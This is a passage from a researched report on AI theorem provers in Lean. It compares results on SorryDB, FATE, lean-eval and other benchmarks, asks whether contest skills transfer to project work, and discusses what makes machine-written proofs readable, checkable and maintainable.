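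The repository counts add up exactly if 20 of these benchmark tasks came from miniF2F, 20 from Google DeepMind's collection of IMO problems and 8 from Verina, a benchmark for program verification. Most were therefore olympiad-style problems, which require proving a whole theorem and use few definitions outside Mathlib. The specialized provers had trained on this format, and proofs of many miniF2F problems were already public. The provers' better results could reflect skill at contest mathematics, familiarity with the format or memory of particular proofs. With only 48 tasks in the category, the score of a prover that solved half of them would also have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

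The olympiad problems in SorryDB's sample may have slightly raised Goedel-Prover-V2's overall success rate. In one of Leang and colleagues' experiments, it solved 88% of miniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts. If it did equally well on the 20 olympiad problems in the sample, they account for about 18 of the 113 tasks it solved, and its success rate on the other tasks was just under 10%.

### What could explain the gap

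The best agent, which uses Gemini 3 Flash, beat Goedel-Prover-V2 by 19 percentage points. Without library search, Gemini 3 Flash's score falls from 30.3% to 27.9%. Without error messages, it falls to 20.5%, even with twice as many attempts. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from tools and feedback that Goedel-Prover-V2 did not have. The other nine points are the difference between the two models when both had 32 independent attempts.

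That nine-point gap depends on which general-purpose model is compared. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.2 beat Goedel-Prover-V2 by only 1.9 points, which could be chance, and Qwen 3 did worse than Goedel-Prover-V2. These results are therefore weak evidence that training on competition problems made a model worse at project work.

The lack of feedback may have particularly hurt Goedel-Prover-V2, because its developers had trained it to revise proofs using Lean's error messages. If feedback had raised its score in the same proportion as it did for Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.5, it would have solved 15% to 20% of the tasks. This is only a guess, since Requena and colleagues found that more capable models gain more from such a setup.

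Other experiments found even larger effects. On *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark for formalizing advanced mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 36 and 45 of 72 problems when they had tools for running Lean. Without those tools, Gemini solved 1 and GPT solved 4. Results from the same model can also differ greatly between two agents that both use error messages. *h1* reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems in Requena and colleagues' agent but 69 in the h1 agent, both with a limit of $20 per problem. The older agent rewrote the whole proof after each failure, while h1 let the model make small edits and check each one. This 51-point difference is larger than the range of scores on SorryDB.

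Model size could explain some of the remaining nine points. Kimina has 8 billion parameters and Goedel-Prover-V2 has 32 billion, and the leading general-purpose models are probably much larger. But a larger specialized prover without feedback might not have done much better. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) gave provers 64 attempts at each of 100 algebra problems at the level of a graduate course. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, solved three, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved two.

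The specialized provers were also trained on older versions of Lean, while most of the snapshot uses versions 4.22 to 4.27, so they may have used outdated lemma names. Letson and colleagues did not measure how many failures this mismatch caused. Wrong imports made many of the Gemini models' attempts fail in Requena and colleagues' experiments, but they should matter less on SorryDB because the file already has its imports.

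They also don't give separate scores for whole theorems and for gaps in the middle of a proof. Specialized provers were trained to write whole proofs, which could explain anywhere from almost none to most of the remaining difference in performance.

Unprovable tasks can't explain why one prover beat another, because they lower every prover's score by the same proportion. If a fifth of the tasks had no proof, the best agent's success rate on the rest would be 38% and Goedel-Prover-V2's would be 14%, the same ratio as before. Unprovable tasks could explain some of the gap between the best agent's score and 100%, but the results establish only that at least 35.7% of the tasks are provable.

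Some tasks in the sample are far beyond ordinary project work, with 20 from Formal Conjectures and 14 from a repository on the Millennium Prize Problems. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than any in the table, h1 settled 8 of 236 open targets from Formal Conjectures. It also disproved several statements that were false because of formalization errors, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. But leaving out all 34 of these tasks would raise the best agent's score to at most 31.4%, so any large group of unprovable tasks would have to be among the other tasks.

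The most serious limitation is that Letson and colleagues did not run the strongest specialized provers, such as Seed-Prover 1.5 and AxiomProver. These were often available only in closed trials, whose terms ruled out systematic testing. The results are therefore weak evidence about specialized provers in general. AxiomProver now leads lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* with 264 problems solved.

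Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 11.3% on SorryDB, far below its score on miniF2F but similar to its results on PutnamBench, where it had solved 7% of problems in one set of results and 13% with 184 attempts. The systems also rank in broadly the same order on SorryDB and PutnamBench, with agents built on general-purpose models first, Goedel-Prover-V2 well behind and Kimina last.

Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. Letson and colleagues planned a new snapshot every six months, but as of early December 2026 there seem to be no published results from a later one. According to SorryDB's GitHub page, the team still hopes to host a public leaderboard eventually.

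### Theorems that people have already proved

*RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) uses 613 theorems that had already been proved in six real projects, including the formalizations of Carleson's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, so every task is known to be possible. It includes only theorems that appear in a project's blueprint and leaves out the smaller lemmas that contributors added along the way. The human proofs of the chosen theorems average 16.6 lines, compared with 6.6 for the smaller lemmas.

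The tests had two modes. In normal mode, the prover received the earlier part of the file without the smaller lemmas, so it might have to find and prove them itself. In easy mode, it could use them. The best prover, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 8.8% of the theorems in normal mode and 14.7% in easy mode, with 128 attempts at each theorem. The same model solved about 76% of miniF2F with only 32 attempts.

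Adding the blueprint's proof in ordinary language raised the normal-mode score only to 10.3%. Some of these proofs were too terse to help a reader who didn't know the rest of the project. Results also varied by project, with a best score of 32.1% (27 of 84 theorems) on one about the exponent-3 case of Fermat's Last Theorem and 2.7% (3 of 110) on one about Carleson's theorem.

The provers mostly solved theorems that people could prove in a few lines. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's successful proofs averaged six lines, and nearly all of the proofs the provers found were longer than the human proofs of the same theorems.

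These results help rule out some explanations for the low scores on SorryDB. The score here was low even though the tasks were all whole, provable theorems and used Lean versions 4.7 to 4.14, which are older than the DeepSeek prover. The provers' small size and lack of error messages remain possible explanations. Poiroux and colleagues say their results very likely underestimate the best achievable performance, although they doubted that the full-size DeepSeek model would do well either. Some proofs may have leaked into the training data because the projects were public, but leakage would have inflated the scores.

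The gain in easy mode suggests that small provers struggle to work out which lemmas a proof needs. In *TheoremBench*, Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with classical theorems. They gave the prover either the theorem alone or the theorem with the earlier results used in its known proof added as hypotheses. The added hypotheses supplied the lemmas and also showed which facts were relevant.

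With 64 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 improved from proving 5.3% of the theorems to 26.3%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 57 theorems, in which case the number proved rose from 3 to 15. An 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 improved from 5.3% to 12.3%, and Kimina only from 5.3% to 7.0%. A prover like DeepSeek's would therefore be much more useful in a project where people had already broken the main theorem into lemmas. Even then, its proofs would need tidying, since they were typically about eight times as long as the human ones.

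*VeriSoftBench* (2026), which tests provers on software verification projects in Lean, reports that provers did better when given only the definitions and lemmas a proof depends on than when given the whole repository. They were less likely to succeed when a proof depended on a long chain of definitions and lemmas. Provers tuned for Mathlib-style mathematics transferred poorly to these projects.

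### Category theory and advanced algebra

Two other benchmarks test whether provers can handle more abstract mathematics than contests require. Their problems are self-contained, like contest problems, but come from textbooks, exams and research papers.

*LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 statements from category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. The best of five general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 12% of them in four attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 9%, Goedel-Prover-V2 5% and Kimina 2%, with 32 attempts each. The team's agent, which could search Mathlib and revise a proof up to four times, reached 21% with Opus 4.5 and 24% with GPT-5.2.

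Two months later, Requena and colleagues' agent proved 59% with Opus 4.5 and up to 50 rounds of revision. This is the latest published score. The same model had previously proved 12%, so the improvement came from the agent and the extra computing.

Xu and colleagues emphasize that Opus 4.5's original score fell from 55% on easy problems to zero on the hardest, which they see as a failure to combine ideas. Some of this drop follows from how they labelled the problems. Half of each difficulty rating depended on how many of the same five models could prove the problem with the team's agent, so the models were bound to do badly on problems labelled hard.

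Jiang and colleagues' *FATE* covers algebra at three levels. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems from honors and graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. To check the difficulty, Jiang and colleagues gave doctoral students and postdocs in algebra five problems each, in ordinary language, with two and a half hours to solve them. They solved 73% of their FATE-H problems and 21% of their FATE-X problems.

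The first Lean results, in November 2025, were far lower, with no model solving more than three problems in FATE-H or any in FATE-X. Jiang and colleagues found that the models' reasoning in ordinary language was much more accurate than their Lean code. Many of the errors came from inventing Mathlib lemmas or writing poor Lean, mistakes that error messages and a search tool can help correct.

| Date | System | FATE-H | FATE-X |
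|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 3% | 0% |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 80% | 33% |
| February 2026 | Minimal agent, Opus 4.5 | 66% | 24% |
| July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | – | 34% |
| October 2026 | h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | 43% |
| October 2026 | h1, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 90% |

The best score on FATE-X rose from 0% to 90% in less than a year. The latest result cost about $38 per problem. That score may be close to the maximum, because the prover Maestro disproved six of the 100 statements, so h1 could not have scored more than 94% unless it counted disproofs or used a corrected copy of the benchmark.

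Seed-Prover 1.5's result is also the best evidence against the claim that specialized provers generally do badly outside contests. Like Kimina and Goedel-Prover-V2, it was trained with reinforcement learning, but it could run Lean and search Mathlib while it worked. The early scores near zero were accurate for models that had to write a whole proof without feedback, but within two months they were a poor guide to specialized provers.

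Library search matters more on these problems than in contests. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with and without a tool that finds lemmas by following the dependencies between Mathlib's theorems. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent solved 47 FATE-H problems without the tool and 71 with it. On 50 research-level theorems from Mathlib, the tool raised the number solved from 23 to 41 and cut the cost by about a fifth. On 60 olympiad problems, it raised the number solved only from 24 to 31 and increased the cost by 40% to 88%. Developers who tested only on the olympiad problems might have decided that the tool was not worth using.

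FATE-X also gives some indication of how an agent copes with unfamiliar definitions, one of the main difficulties in a project. In 38 of its problems, the file introduces definitions that Mathlib lacked (2.4 on average), and the prover has to work out their basic properties itself. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 failed ten of the FATE-X problems, so it solved at least 28 of these 38. But a project may have hundreds of such definitions spread over many files, while h1 works on a single file.

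## Do the systems that solved the competition benchmarks also succeed elsewhere?

Several of the leaders on PutnamBench also do much better than other systems on harder or more practical tests, which suggests that competition scores are of some use as a guide to other work. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), by mid-May Aleph had solved 668 of PutnamBench's 672 problems and also led on lean-eval, a benchmark of difficult theorems, and on two benchmarks of software verification. Less than three weeks later, the leader on lean-eval was Seed Prover from ByteDance, whose provers had already solved nearly all of miniF2F and 580 PutnamBench problems.

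### How lean-eval works

lean-eval is the Lean project's benchmark and public leaderboard for hard formalization problems. Most of its problems are theorems whose statements require only existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of setup. The organizers prefer theorems with a published proof and usually avoid open problems. Anyone can propose a theorem, and the organizers review it before adding it.

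The catalogue, lean-eval's *Problems*, often sketches the known proof. One entry is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves some point where it was. If every point moved, one could draw a ray from each point's image through the point to the surface. Moving each point along its ray to the surface would map the whole ball continuously onto its surface while keeping the surface fixed, which is topologically impossible. The prover has to turn such a sketch, or a full paper, into Lean and build whatever theory Mathlib lacks, a task closer to the Carleson project than to a Putnam exam.

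A few of lean-eval's problems also require the prover to write definitions. SorryDB avoids such problems because Lean can't check whether a definition is the right one, but lean-eval lists theorems that the prover must prove about its definition. For example, one problem requires a procedure that removes phrases like "there is a y" from formulas about real numbers, so that "there is a y with y² = x" becomes "x ≥ 0". The prover must write the procedure and prove that its output has no such phrases and is equivalent to the input. It must also prove that a real number is a square exactly when it is not negative, which guards against a mistake in the benchmark's own definition of a formula.

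According to lean-eval's *Submit*, the grader copies the entrant's proof files onto a clean copy of the problem and ignores everything else, so changes to the theorem statement have no effect. A program called comparator then checks that the submission proves the original theorem. The repository's guide, lean-eval's *Lean Eval*, adds that Lean's own checker and another called NanoDa must both accept the proof.

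Any correct proof gets full credit on lean-eval. Its organizers state that they are not trying to measure whether a system can write readable or reusable code or follow good Lean practice. A high score therefore shows that a prover can prove hard theorems, but people might still not want its proofs in their projects.

### The early scores

The organizers hoped that most of the problems would be out of reach of public frontier models at launch, even with simple software to coordinate them. The results repository dates from April 2026. By 14 May, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph had solved 31 of the 60 problems and Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, had solved 27. Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 19 with human guidance. The public model's result was therefore roughly what the organizers had hoped for, but Aleph, a more elaborate agent, had already solved more than half of the problems.

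Aristotle was at a disadvantage because the organizers used it to screen candidate problems and typically dropped any that it could solve with a single query. It trailed Aleph by only four problems, so it would have beaten Aleph if the organizers had kept the dropped problems and Aleph had failed more than four of them.

On 1 June, Seed Prover led lean-eval with 45 problems solved. The lean-eval page gave a total of 112, which matches the number of main problems in the June catalogue, excluding seven that only test the software. By late November the total had risen to 304, and Axiom Math's prover led with 264 solved. If 304 is also the number of problems, the best score rose from 40% to 87% while the benchmark nearly tripled in size.

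### Three of the solved theorems

By June, Seed Prover had proved John Nash's theorem that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each player chooses among their options with set probabilities, and nobody gains by changing only their own probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player picks each option a third of the time. Seed Prover had also proved Brouwer's theorem, a standard tool for proving Nash's.

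Axiom Prover proved Mihăilescu's theorem, which says that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive whole numbers that are both perfect powers, leaving aside 0 and 1. A slightly simplified version looks like this:

```lean
theorem consecutive_powers (x y m n : ℕ)
    (hy : 0 < y) (hm : 2 ≤ m) (hn : 2 ≤ n)
    (h : x ^ m = y ^ n + 1) :
    x ^ m = 9 ∧ y ^ n = 8 := by
  sorry
```

This statement could pass for a PutnamBench problem, since it can be stated using only whole numbers and powers. But mathematicians took more than 150 years to prove it, and the known proof uses a lot of algebraic number theory.

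The three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture concerns sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025 that in three-dimensional space it must still have dimension 3. Axiom Prover and a team called Humanfia have both proved the formal version. A system that could only solve contest problems probably could not have done this.

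### What a place on the leaderboard means

According to leanprover's *lean-eval-leaderboard* (2026), a solved problem stays on an entrant's record even if a later submission no longer proves it. The leaderboard does not count failed attempts or rank entrants by cost, so a score shows only what a team has proved so far.

Entrants supply the model names as free text. Humanfia, in second place with 262 problems, is listed under a misspelling of its name, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the only model. According to its notes, many of the proofs came from other general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.

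Entrants also differ in how much they help their systems. Lean's news page for July lists a 1.2-million-line proof, written with human involvement, that Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false. Humanfia says that machines wrote its recent proofs in full, but its staff built the software that splits each theorem into parts. For several theorems, they also prepared notes on the proof strategy, the relevant papers and a few Lean lemmas for the system to start from.

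Solutions can import code from Lean Pool, a collection of 406 formalization projects with nearly 15 million lines. Humanfia's proof of a 2013 theorem by John Pardon, about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces, imports ten of these projects. Judging by their names, at least five of the ten cover lean-eval problems, including Brouwer's theorem, the Schoenflies theorem and the classification of surfaces. Some of the improvement since June may therefore come from a larger stock of existing proofs. This makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of the prover, but contributors to real projects also reuse other people's results.

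### Software verification

Logical Intelligence's other two benchmarks are about software verification, which means proving that a program always does what its author intended. For a sorting program, one might prove that the output is always in order and contains exactly the same items as the input.

VeriSoftBench comes closest to testing the mismatch charge because its proofs depend on definitions from particular software projects. Provers tuned for Mathlib-style mathematics had done poorly on it. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph solved 94% of 100 tasks, compared with 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. Aleph's lead over Aristotle is too large to be due to chance, however much the sets of tasks they solved overlap. On Verina, which also tests program verification, Aleph scored 100% and Aristotle 96.8%. Logical Intelligence says that Verina's authors confirmed Aleph's result.

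These are strong results for a system that also leads on contest problems, but they may overstate how well it would do on ordinary software. Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) argue in *FVSpec* that software built for verification from the start is much easier to verify than typical software. They collected 7,413 distinct tests from public Python projects, each checking a general property on random inputs. An AI agent turned about a third of the tests into Lean theorems, often producing several versions of the same test.

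Three general-purpose models with access to Lean solved an average of 70% of a sample of easy problems and 49% of a sample of hard ones. Another language model had classified 62% of the full collection as hard, which suggests an overall rate of around 57%, but its difficulty predictions were right only about 70% of the time. The translations are also imperfect. In 41% of the problems, for example, the Lean version has only a placeholder for the program, so proving the theorem establishes little about the original code. The results at least show that a general-purpose model can prove many properties of programs without the elaborate workflow of a system like Aleph.

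### Do the rankings agree?

The table's scores come from the developers, the benchmark creators and the leaderboards. The lean-eval column covers 60 problems in May, 112 in June and 304 in November. The lean-eval leaderboard lists Seed Prover without a version number.

| System | PutnamBench | FATE-X | lean-eval | VeriSoftBench | Verina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph | 99% | – | 31 of 60 | 94% | 100% |
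| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 88% | 33% | 45 of 112 | – | – |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 87% | 34% | – | – | – |
| Minimal agent, Opus 4.5 | 55% | 24% | – | – | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Axiom Prover | – | – | 264 of 304 | – | – |
| Humanfia | – | – | 262 of 304 | – | – |
| Aristotle | – | – | 27 of 60 | 69% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 65% | – |

The four systems with scores on both PutnamBench and FATE-X, the set of advanced algebra problems, rank in nearly the same order on each. Only Seed-Prover and Leanstral switch places, and they are practically tied on both benchmarks. Rankings on two unrelated benchmarks would match at least this closely about one time in six, so the similarity is only weak evidence that PutnamBench and FATE-X measure the same skill.

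The comparison with lean-eval is less clear. Aleph was well ahead of Seed-Prover on PutnamBench, but Seed-Prover led lean-eval in June. That could be because ByteDance had entered a newer version of Seed-Prover, or because Aleph had not attempted the problems added since May. Aleph beat Aristotle on all three benchmarks where both have scores, although its lead of 31 to 27 on lean-eval could be due to chance.

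More than half of the table is empty, and no system has a score in every column. The gaps are unlikely to be random, because developers choose which results to announce, and a developer who publishes only good results will seem to have a system that is good at everything. Logical Intelligence announced results on four benchmarks, with Aleph first on all of them. If the company had tested Aleph on a fifth and it had done badly, nobody outside the company would know.

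The systems also come from different times. Almost everything about provers improved between 2025 and 2026, so any two benchmarks will tend to rank an old prover below a new one, even if scores on one don't predict scores on the other among provers of the same age. Much of the agreement in the table comes from Goedel-Prover-V2, an older model that had no library search.

### Transfer or general improvement

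Two explanations are plausible for why the same systems do well on several benchmarks. Skills learned from contest problems, such as planning a long proof, may transfer to other work. Or better general-purpose models and agents may have raised all the scores, with contest practice contributing little.

The difference matters to anyone using the scores to choose a prover. If skills transfer, training a prover on contest problems also makes it more useful. If both scores just depend on the underlying model, they will diverge once someone trains specifically for contests. *miniCTX* had already reported a small example in 2024, in which two models scored almost equally on miniF2F but very differently on theorems from real projects.

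Seed-Prover 1.5 and the minimal agent of Requena and colleagues can be roughly compared because they came out two months apart. ByteDance trained Seed-Prover for theorem proving, while the agent used Claude Opus 4.5 with no special training. Percentages are hard to compare near the top and bottom of the scale, so odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, are a better measure. Seed-Prover's odds were about six times the agent's on PutnamBench (88% against 55%). On the algebra sets, they were about twice the agent's on FATE-H (80% against 66%) and 1.6 times on the harder FATE-X (33% against 24%).

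The specialized system lost most, but not all, of its advantage when tested on algebra. This is consistent with partial transfer, but the two systems had different budgets, and the gap on FATE-X is small enough to be due to chance.

Other results point towards general improvement. Humanfia used general-purpose models and finished within two problems of Axiom Prover. Logical Intelligence can replace the models underlying its agent Aleph, and did so between runs on PutnamBench, so Aleph's success on several benchmarks may be due as much to those models as to anything learned from contests. Gemini 3 Pro came within four points of Aristotle on VeriSoftBench.

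Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, tested general-purpose models on parts of miniF2F and miniCTX. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall. The results can help someone choose a general-purpose model for a project, but they cannot show whether contest practice helped either model.

A direct experiment would train one copy of a language model on contest problems and a second, at the same cost, on lemmas from libraries and projects, and give a third no extra training. All three would then run in the same agent, with the same budget, on unfinished proofs from real projects. If contest skills transfer, the contest-trained copy should finish more proofs than the copy with no extra training. Comparing it with the lemma-trained copy would show whether contest problems are a better use of the money than lemmas.

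Such an experiment would need about 1,400 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 35%, or fewer if every model attempted the same tasks. SorryDB's January snapshot had 5,663 tasks. A developer could also run a version that takes fewer resources, by saving copies of a prover during contest training and testing each on project tasks. If the prover's contest score rose while its project score stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against transfer.

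These comparisons have to keep the agent the same, because changing it can affect results more than changing the model. ProofBench, which Vals AI created with a team of Lean experts, is a step toward this. Epoch AI describes it as a private set of 100 theorems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, on which models get library search, tools for running code and up to 40 turns per problem.

### How soon harder benchmarks fill up

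Benchmarks of research-level theorems have not stayed difficult for long. lean-eval reached 87% about six months after its first results, even though the organizers kept adding problems, whereas PutnamBench lasted 25 months. Axiom Prover made all of its submissions between 29 August and 15 October, so it may never have attempted some of the 40 problems it has not solved.

lean-eval's two leaders, only two problems apart, are already too close to separate. Adding harder problems can spread the leaders out again, and the organizers are also adding software-verification problems. But each addition changes what a given percentage means, so a fair comparison requires the two systems to have attempted the same problems. Verina has no room left at all for a system to outscore Aleph, and VeriSoftBench has only six tasks' worth.

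## What makes a machine-checked proof useful to the people who receive it?

On lean-eval, any correct proof earns full credit, however long or tangled it is. The people who receive it still have to find out what it proves and get it to compile on their own computers. If they want to build on it, they also need code they can navigate, and somebody has to repair that code when Lean changes.

### Reading the statement

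In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena project, then wrote a guide to what "checked in Lean" means, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One of its examples is a definition much like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ,
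    3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The definition makes a claim similar to Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. This claim is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition has to require a and b to be positive, because excluding only that case would still allow 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The file still compiles because `def` only names the claim and does not assert that it is true.

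This mistake would come to light as soon as somebody tried to prove the claim, because a false claim can't be proved. A claim that is merely weaker than intended can go unnoticed, as the oversimplified problems in miniF2F did. Of the 290 OpenAI results that have Lean code, about 38 (13%) don't state the paper's main theorem in that code. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

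OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself. He has no reason to think the other results would fail his tests. But someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume Lean had checked the conjecture.

The problem grows when anyone can submit proofs. The website Left to Solve invites people to have their AI agents attempt 45,232 open problems, and news coverage in early December credited it with 2,616 solutions. According to Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), thousands of submissions that passed the mechanical check need further judgment, and many address the wrong question.

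### Definitions that nobody has checked

Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state because it needs only whole numbers and powers. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, is much harder to state. A proposed Lean version of the statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups has the same difficulty. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem sorts them into infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The file with the Lean statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, including definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib lacks. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the other 98% or so, but an expert still has a lot of dense material to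 check. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If the code had mistakenly defined some other group in place of one of the sporadic groups, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist.

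This argument is better for detecting a list that is too short than one that is too long. If the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, extra entries do not make it false. A definition that wrongly covered extra groups would even make the proof easier.

Further theorems about the definitions can catch such errors. For example, the smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements and is the only simple group of that size. A proof that the group defined in Lean is simple and has 7,920 elements would therefore show that the definition is right. A reader would only have to understand "simple" and "number of elements", which are in Mathlib.

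### Compiling Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the code has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, helped to build. DAPLab (2026) says the code is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

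The statement was the easy part to trust because, according to Anthropic's announcement, an automatic comparison confirmed that it matches Mathlib's own statement of the theorem. According to the same announcement, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Before trying to compile the code, Buzzard isolated it from the rest of his computer, since unknown code could in theory delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The code compiled on that machine and passed the comparison. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, and that the code was three to four times slower per line. Moving between files could be sluggish even on the larger machine, and Buzzard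 found it easier to explore the proof through web pages that Anthropic supplied.

For somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, the proof's size is a minor inconvenience, because one trusted person with a large enough computer can compile the proof and report the result. But a number theorist who wants to use one lemma from the proof has to find it and then build everything it depends on, unless somebody supplies compiled files for their version of Lean.

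Buzzard has £1 million of public funding for a five-year project to formalize the same theorem, and he says he still has work to do after Anthropic's proof. The proof goes well beyond one of his goals, which was only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. But he also promised to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive guide to the modern proof. Anthropic's agents followed a 1995 account of the original argument, and Buzzard doubts that the company will write such a guide.

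The formalization also shows how reuse can save work. Anthropic's argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier formalization by four mathematicians covers the odd "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so together the two cover every odd prime exponent. The agents' own code is harder to reuse, and Anthropic says it is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept".

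### How much of a machine proof is padding?

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a prover for any proof that Lean accepts, so it doesn't discourage long proofs. Seed-Prover's proof of the first problem from the 2025 IMO is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as a proof in ordinary language.

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten such proofs. The model generates many rewrites of a proof, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid rewrite becomes the starting point for the next round. They tested it on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, using six rounds of 64 attempts and two of 1,024. On average, it shortened a miniF2F proof by 87% and a PutnamBench proof by 57%.

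Those percentages count every proof equally, although the long ones shrank less. The average lengths, in tokens, give a better idea of how much code remained:

| Proofs | Original | Idle commands deleted | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (194) | 334 | 302 | 75 |
| PutnamBench (75) | 1,468 | 1,359 | 811 |

By this measure, total code fell by 78% on miniF2F and 45% on PutnamBench. The middle column comes from a simple program that deletes tactics with no effect on the proof, which made up between 7% and 10% of the original code. Most of the remaining reduction came from finding a shorter argument or a better tactic. In one case, the model reduced the shortest available proof of a Putnam problem from 1,097 tokens to 76.

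The length of a machine proof is a poor guide to how hard the theorem is. When a colleague writes a 50-page proof, a mathematician can usually assume that the problem needed about 50 pages. Readers can't assume the same of Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs, although these date from 2025 and newer provers may write more concisely.

Shortening was less effective on the longest proofs. With about ten times as many attempts, Gu and colleagues cut Seed-Prover's four IMO proofs by 44% to 54%. The longest still had more than 20,000 tokens, so few people would read it for pleasure or to learn from it.

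Shorter proofs usually compile faster too. Of the 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 compiled more than 10% faster after shortening, and 22 of those more than 50% faster. A few proofs became much slower, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command that checks every case. When Gu and colleagues had the system minimize computing effort instead of length, this stopped happening on miniF2F, and the proofs were only slightly longer.

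Length is also an imperfect measure of readability. The two-line proof near the start of the first section, that ab ≤ 1 when a² + b² = 2, fits on one line:

```lean
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

This gives the same fact to the same tactic. An experienced Lean user may prefer it, but a newcomer no longer sees the line that stated the useful inequality. In a proof of several hundred lines, such intermediate claims are often the only part a person can follow without running Lean.

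### Surviving the next update

Even a short and readable proof can stop compiling when Lean or Mathlib changes. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, two Mathlib maintainers, proposed a library called "merely true" for AI-written mathematics. Approved contributors could add anything that compiled without `sorry` or new axioms, and nobody would review it by hand. With each new version of Lean, the maintainers would update the library and delete every file that no longer compiled. They hoped that AI agents would then repair and restore the deleted files.

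The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, worried that large parts of the library would regularly vanish. A rough calculation supports this. If an update has an independent 1% chance of breaking each file, a theorem that depends on 100 files has about a 37% chance of surviving (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

thequantummilkman would prefer to replace each broken proof with `sorry`. Files that use the theorem could then still compile, because they need its statement and not the details of its proof. The damage would stay in one place until an agent repaired it, although every theorem that relied on the gap would lack a complete proof in the meantime.

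A proof's qualities can also conflict. One powerful search tactic may replace twenty explicit steps, but a small change to how the tactic searches can make it fail, while the explicit steps might have kept working. A library's maintainers may therefore prefer longer proofs than its readers do.

### Getting a proof into Mathlib

The surest way to have other people maintain a result is to get it into Mathlib, whose main version must always compile and contain no `sorry`. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* allows AI-written code if contributors name the tools they used, explain how they used them, understand everything the AI wrote, and can vouch for all of the code.

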